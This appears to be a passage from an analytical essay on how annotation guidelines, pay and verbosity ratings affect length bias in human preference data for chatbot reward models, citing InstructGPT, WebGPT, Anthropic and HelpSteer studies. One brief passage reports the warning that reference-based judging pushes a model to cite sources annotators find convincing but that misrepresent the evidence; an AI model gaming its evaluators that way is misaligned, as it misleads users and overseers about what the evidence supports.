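| Error checklist (Hosking and colleagues) | Mark repetition and irrelevance | Check facts on Wikipedia or Google |

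These guidelines may not be typical of those used for current chatbots. In 2024, Wang and colleagues noted that developers of most leading models released little detail about their preference data.

### Rules against rambling

A rule like OpenAI's sets no length limit, so it depends on annotators noticing when an answer is too long. A fixed limit would be worse, because the right length depends on the question. If annotators applied a limit strict enough for a question about a date to a request for legal advice, they would penalise useful content.

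Bai and colleagues at Anthropic printed some of InstructGPT's answers beside those of their own model. When asked why birds migrate south, InstructGPT answered in 11 words and Anthropic's model in 56. But InstructGPT gave the longer answer when asked for a sentence using "serendipity".

Even if InstructGPT was generally briefer, the rule may not be the reason. OpenAI first trained the model to imitate answers written by people, and the answers to real customers' prompts averaged only 88 tokens. The model could have learned to be brief from those examples before anyone compared its answers.

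When GPT-4o labelled pairs of answers for Wen and colleagues, it still favoured longer ones despite an instruction to ignore length. Human annotators might follow such an instruction better or worse than GPT-4o did.

Annotators may also miss faults that a rule tells them to penalize. Hosking and colleagues asked annotators to check whether an answer repeated list items or kept reusing the same phrase. In confident and technical answers, annotators still reported much less repetition than the researchers found.

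### Truthfulness first, and who checks the facts

Ranking truthfulness above helpfulness should stop a long, inaccurate answer from beating a short, accurate one. But the ranking affects a choice only if the annotator notices the error. Annotators in Hosking and colleagues' experiment marked factual errors in 4.3% of ordinary answers. If errors in the two answers are independent, annotators would see an error in exactly one of them in about 8% of pairs:

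2 × 0.043 × (1 − 0.043) = 0.082

When truthfulness doesn't settle a pair, annotators would nearly always have to choose on other grounds, possibly including length. The researchers found errors in 20.3% of the answers they checked. If annotators had found errors at that rate, truthfulness would have settled about 32% of pairs. The ranking can therefore affect four times as many pairs when annotators check facts well.

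OpenAI also made an exception that let annotators prefer a much more helpful answer if it was only slightly less truthful, outside high-stakes subjects such as medicine or law. A long answer with a small mistake could therefore be preferred. This seems sensible, but it leaves the annotator to decide whether the extra material is worth the mistake.

Bai and colleagues' experience suggests that asking for honesty isn't enough. Their annotators often preferred answers containing web addresses that didn't work. The researchers say these are probably among the easiest lies to expose, but they hadn't expected annotators to do much fact-checking.

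Nakano and colleagues tried to make checking easier instead. Annotators only had to judge whether a reliable reference supported a claim or whether it was common knowledge, without researching whether it was true. They read both answers and their references, rated the sources, and marked each claim for support and relevance before giving an overall verdict. A comparison took about ten minutes on average, while a typical pair in Hosking and colleagues' error-marking task took less than three.

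For most of the project, though, annotators had to follow the full procedure in only 10% of comparisons. In the rest, they could go straight to the final verdict. Marking every claim takes longer for a longer answer, so annotators had an incentive to skip that step for the answers in which they were most likely to miss unsupported claims.

Nakano and colleagues warn that judging claims by their references also encourages a model to pick references that annotators will find convincing, even if they don't fairly reflect the evidence. They found that annotators struggled to spot subtle made-up details, but they didn't report how many errors the procedure caught. A longer answer with more references could look better supported without being more accurate.

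Pay can discourage careful checking too. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.60 per pair for marking errors, so someone who spent three minutes on each pair would earn £12 an hour, while someone who spent six would earn £6. Nakano and colleagues paid by the hour, so working more slowly didn't reduce hourly pay.

Bai and colleagues recruited annotators through Upwork and Amazon Mechanical Turk. They found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour, but the Mechanical Turk annotators worked much faster and supplied about 80% of the data. The researchers did not report whether the two groups differed in how often they preferred the longer answer.

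### Rating verbosity separately

For *HelpSteer* (2023), NVIDIA had about 200 annotators rate answers on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The annotators' training ended with a test on 35 sample answers. For *HelpSteer2*, the company kept the five ratings, each from 0 to 4, but recruited about 1,000 annotators and had at least three people rate each answer.

Separate ratings, unlike a single choice, could help a reward model tell verbosity apart from quality. Wang and colleagues argue that the model can learn this distinction if it also has to predict verbosity.

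The annotators rated verbosity relative to what the user would expect, so two answers of equal length could get different ratings. In one example from the guidelines, a user asks whether a paragraph contains any religious comments, "Yes or No". The answer "No" gets 4 for helpfulness and 0 for verbosity, while a full sentence with the same meaning gets 3 and 2. Annotators who studied this example would have learned that a shorter answer can be more helpful.

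However, the verbosity rating does not measure padding, which annotators recorded separately by ticking boxes for repetition and irrelevant information. An answer could get the highest verbosity rating either because it was repetitive or because it was full of "rich and insightful detail". Verbosity could therefore be uncorrelated with helpfulness overall even if annotators strongly liked detail and strongly disliked padding.

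| | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 497 characters | 1,493 characters |
| Annotators per answer | 1 | 3.41 on average |
| Correlation between helpfulness and verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Correlation between helpfulness and length | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Difference in helpfulness per 1,000 characters | 0.45 points | 0.10 points |

The last row is the correlation with length multiplied by the spread of the helpfulness ratings and divided by the spread of the lengths. The later answers varied more in length, and the same number of extra characters went with a smaller gain in helpfulness, so the correlation didn't fall just because they were more alike.

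Wang and colleagues conclude that verbosity influenced annotators less in HelpSteer2 than in HelpSteer. Rating verbosity separately can't explain the change, because annotators did that for both datasets. The answers had also become three times as long, and an extra 1,000 characters may help the user less when an answer is already full than when it is terse. Annotators with the same tastes could therefore have produced the correlations in both datasets.

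The prompts changed too. HelpSteer's were mostly business tasks involving long documents, while most of HelpSteer2's came from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. The number of annotators may also matter. In HelpSteer, one person gave all five ratings for an answer, so someone impressed by its detail might have raised several of them. Averaging over three or more people reduces the effect of any one person's impression.

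Neither correlation is a longer-answer rate, but a rough conversion is possible. If ratings and lengths both follow a bell curve, and the correlation is the same among answers to one prompt as in the whole dataset, then:

longer-answer rate ≈ 1/2 + arcsin(correlation) / π

The estimated rate at which annotators preferred the longer answer is about 56% for HelpSteer and 53% for HelpSteer2. People chose the longer answer in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, about 58% of pairs from Anthropic's data and 66% of pairs from OpenAssistant. HelpSteer2 may therefore have an unusually small skew towards longer answers, but the estimate is rough and the answers came from different models. HelpSteer2 is public, so anyone could calculate the actual rate.

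### Using the verbosity rating afterwards

A separate rating can also be useful when it doesn't change annotators' judgements, because developers can subtract it from the score. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model based on Llama 3 70B to predict all five ratings, then searched for the best way to combine them for the RewardBench test. They used these weights:

score = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.80 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence + 0.55 × complexity − 0.40 × verbosity

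If the model predicted the guideline ratings for the yes-or-no question exactly, "No" would score 7.6 and the full sentence 6.7. Without the verbosity term, "No" would still score 7.6, but the full sentence would score 7.5. The separate verbosity rating therefore widens the shorter answer's lead from 0.1 to 0.9.

This model scored 88.8% on RewardBench, against 79.1% for the same language model trained on OpenAssistant. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the verbosity term, because the datasets differ in many other ways and Wang and colleagues had tuned the weights. The term also penalises useful detail as much as repetition, although a higher helpfulness rating could offset this penalty.

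Nakano and colleagues trained their reward model to predict some of the other information annotators had recorded, as well as the final verdict, but this didn't significantly improve its accuracy. Their annotators had rated support, relevance and coherence, not verbosity, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from rating length separately.

Annotators may also let one rating influence another, as Wu and Aji's experts did when they judged longer answers more accurate. In HelpSteer2, correctness and helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.94, so they were almost interchangeable.

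Wang and colleagues think accuracy mattered more once most answers had become coherent. But their correctness rating also covered completeness, and the top score required all necessary details. Annotators who liked longer answers could have rated them higher on correctness and helpfulness while also marking them as verbose. A reward model would then learn the preference for length from the correctness ratings.

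### Clearer criteria and more consistent annotators

The best argument for detailed guidelines is that annotators agree more when they have them. HelpSteer2's annotators at first agreed only moderately about helpfulness, with a weighted kappa of 0.465. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, and the weighting makes large disagreements count more than small ones. Wang and colleagues then worked with the company supplying the annotators to clarify how the guidelines applied to difficult cases, such as prompts with unclear instructions. Agreement rose to 0.706 for helpfulness and from 0.342 to 0.536 for verbosity.

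But they changed several other things. They collected up to five ratings per answer and kept the three that agreed most, which raises agreement automatically. The company also removed annotators who often disagreed with the others, and at least two people reviewed each annotation. The project discarded about half of all annotations. The clearer guidelines may have helped, but we can't tell from these figures how much.

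Comparing projects gives a similar impression. Nakano and colleagues' annotators agreed with the researchers 74% of the time, while Bai and colleagues' annotators, who mostly relied on intuition, did so about 63% of the time. The gap isn't all due to guidelines, because Nakano and colleagues also gave annotators a paid trial and counted half an agreement when only one of the two people compared called a tie.

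More agreement between annotators doesn't mean less length bias, since two annotators who always chose the longer answer would agree every time. OpenAI selected annotators partly for agreeing with its researchers' rankings, which would reduce length bias only if the researchers had less of it.

Hou and colleagues say detailed criteria helped make preferences more reliable and consistent. But they also say people tend to prefer longer, well-structured answers, and they balanced the labels by length before training the reward model. The larger ChatGLM model's answers still grew from 306 tokens to 380 with PPO and 411 with DPO. Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether vaguer instructions would have led to a stronger preference for longer answers.

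Requiring annotators to explain their choices in writing might make them think more carefully. Bharadwaj and colleagues required this of all their annotators, so their results can't show whether it affected the preference for length.

Having annotators score answers with a rubric instead of choosing the better one overall could also draw their attention away from length, but it can lose information. In *JudgmentBench*, lawyers recovered the intended quality ranking less accurately with rubrics than with direct choices, though a preference for longer answers may have made the direct choices match that ranking more closely.

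### Testing the instructions themselves

Hosking and colleagues came close to a direct test. One group rated answers by "whatever criteria you think are important", and another rated the same answers after going through the error checklist. The second group's ratings were more closely related to the reported errors, but the average scores hardly differed. In the first experiment, the two groups' averages differed by at most 0.13 points for each of the four models and for the human-written answers. In the second, with five models, the largest difference was 0.11 points, and both groups ranked the models in the same order, apart from a tie in one group.

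The checklist could lower the ratings of padded answers and raise those of concise ones from the same model, so the model's average might barely change even if people treated length differently. Hosking and colleagues published their data, so researchers could check this by comparing how strongly each group's ratings rose with length.

Nakano and colleagues also used two sets of instructions, but for different comparisons. Annotators with the detailed instructions preferred the best model's answers to those of human demonstrators 56% of the time. New annotators with the minimal instructions preferred the model's answers to popular Reddit answers 69% of the time. The difference could easily come from the answers the model was compared with. Giving both sets of instructions for the same pairs would have shown whether the instructions affected people's choices.

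Such an experiment needn't be very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the longer-answer rate from 58% to 53%, researchers would need about 1,550 independent judgements under each set of instructions. At the $0.75 per judgement that Saito and colleagues estimated in 2023, both groups together would cost about $2,300, or more if annotators checked facts carefully.

Some of the pairs should match an answer with a padded copy, and others should match an answer with a version that adds information the user needs. Suppose a rule against rambling lowers the share of annotators choosing the padded copy from 55% to 45%, but also lowers the share choosing the more informative answer from 80% to 70%. The rule would have made annotators prefer brevity without making them better at recognising padding. If only the first figure fell, the rule would have reduced length bias without penalising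 useful detail.
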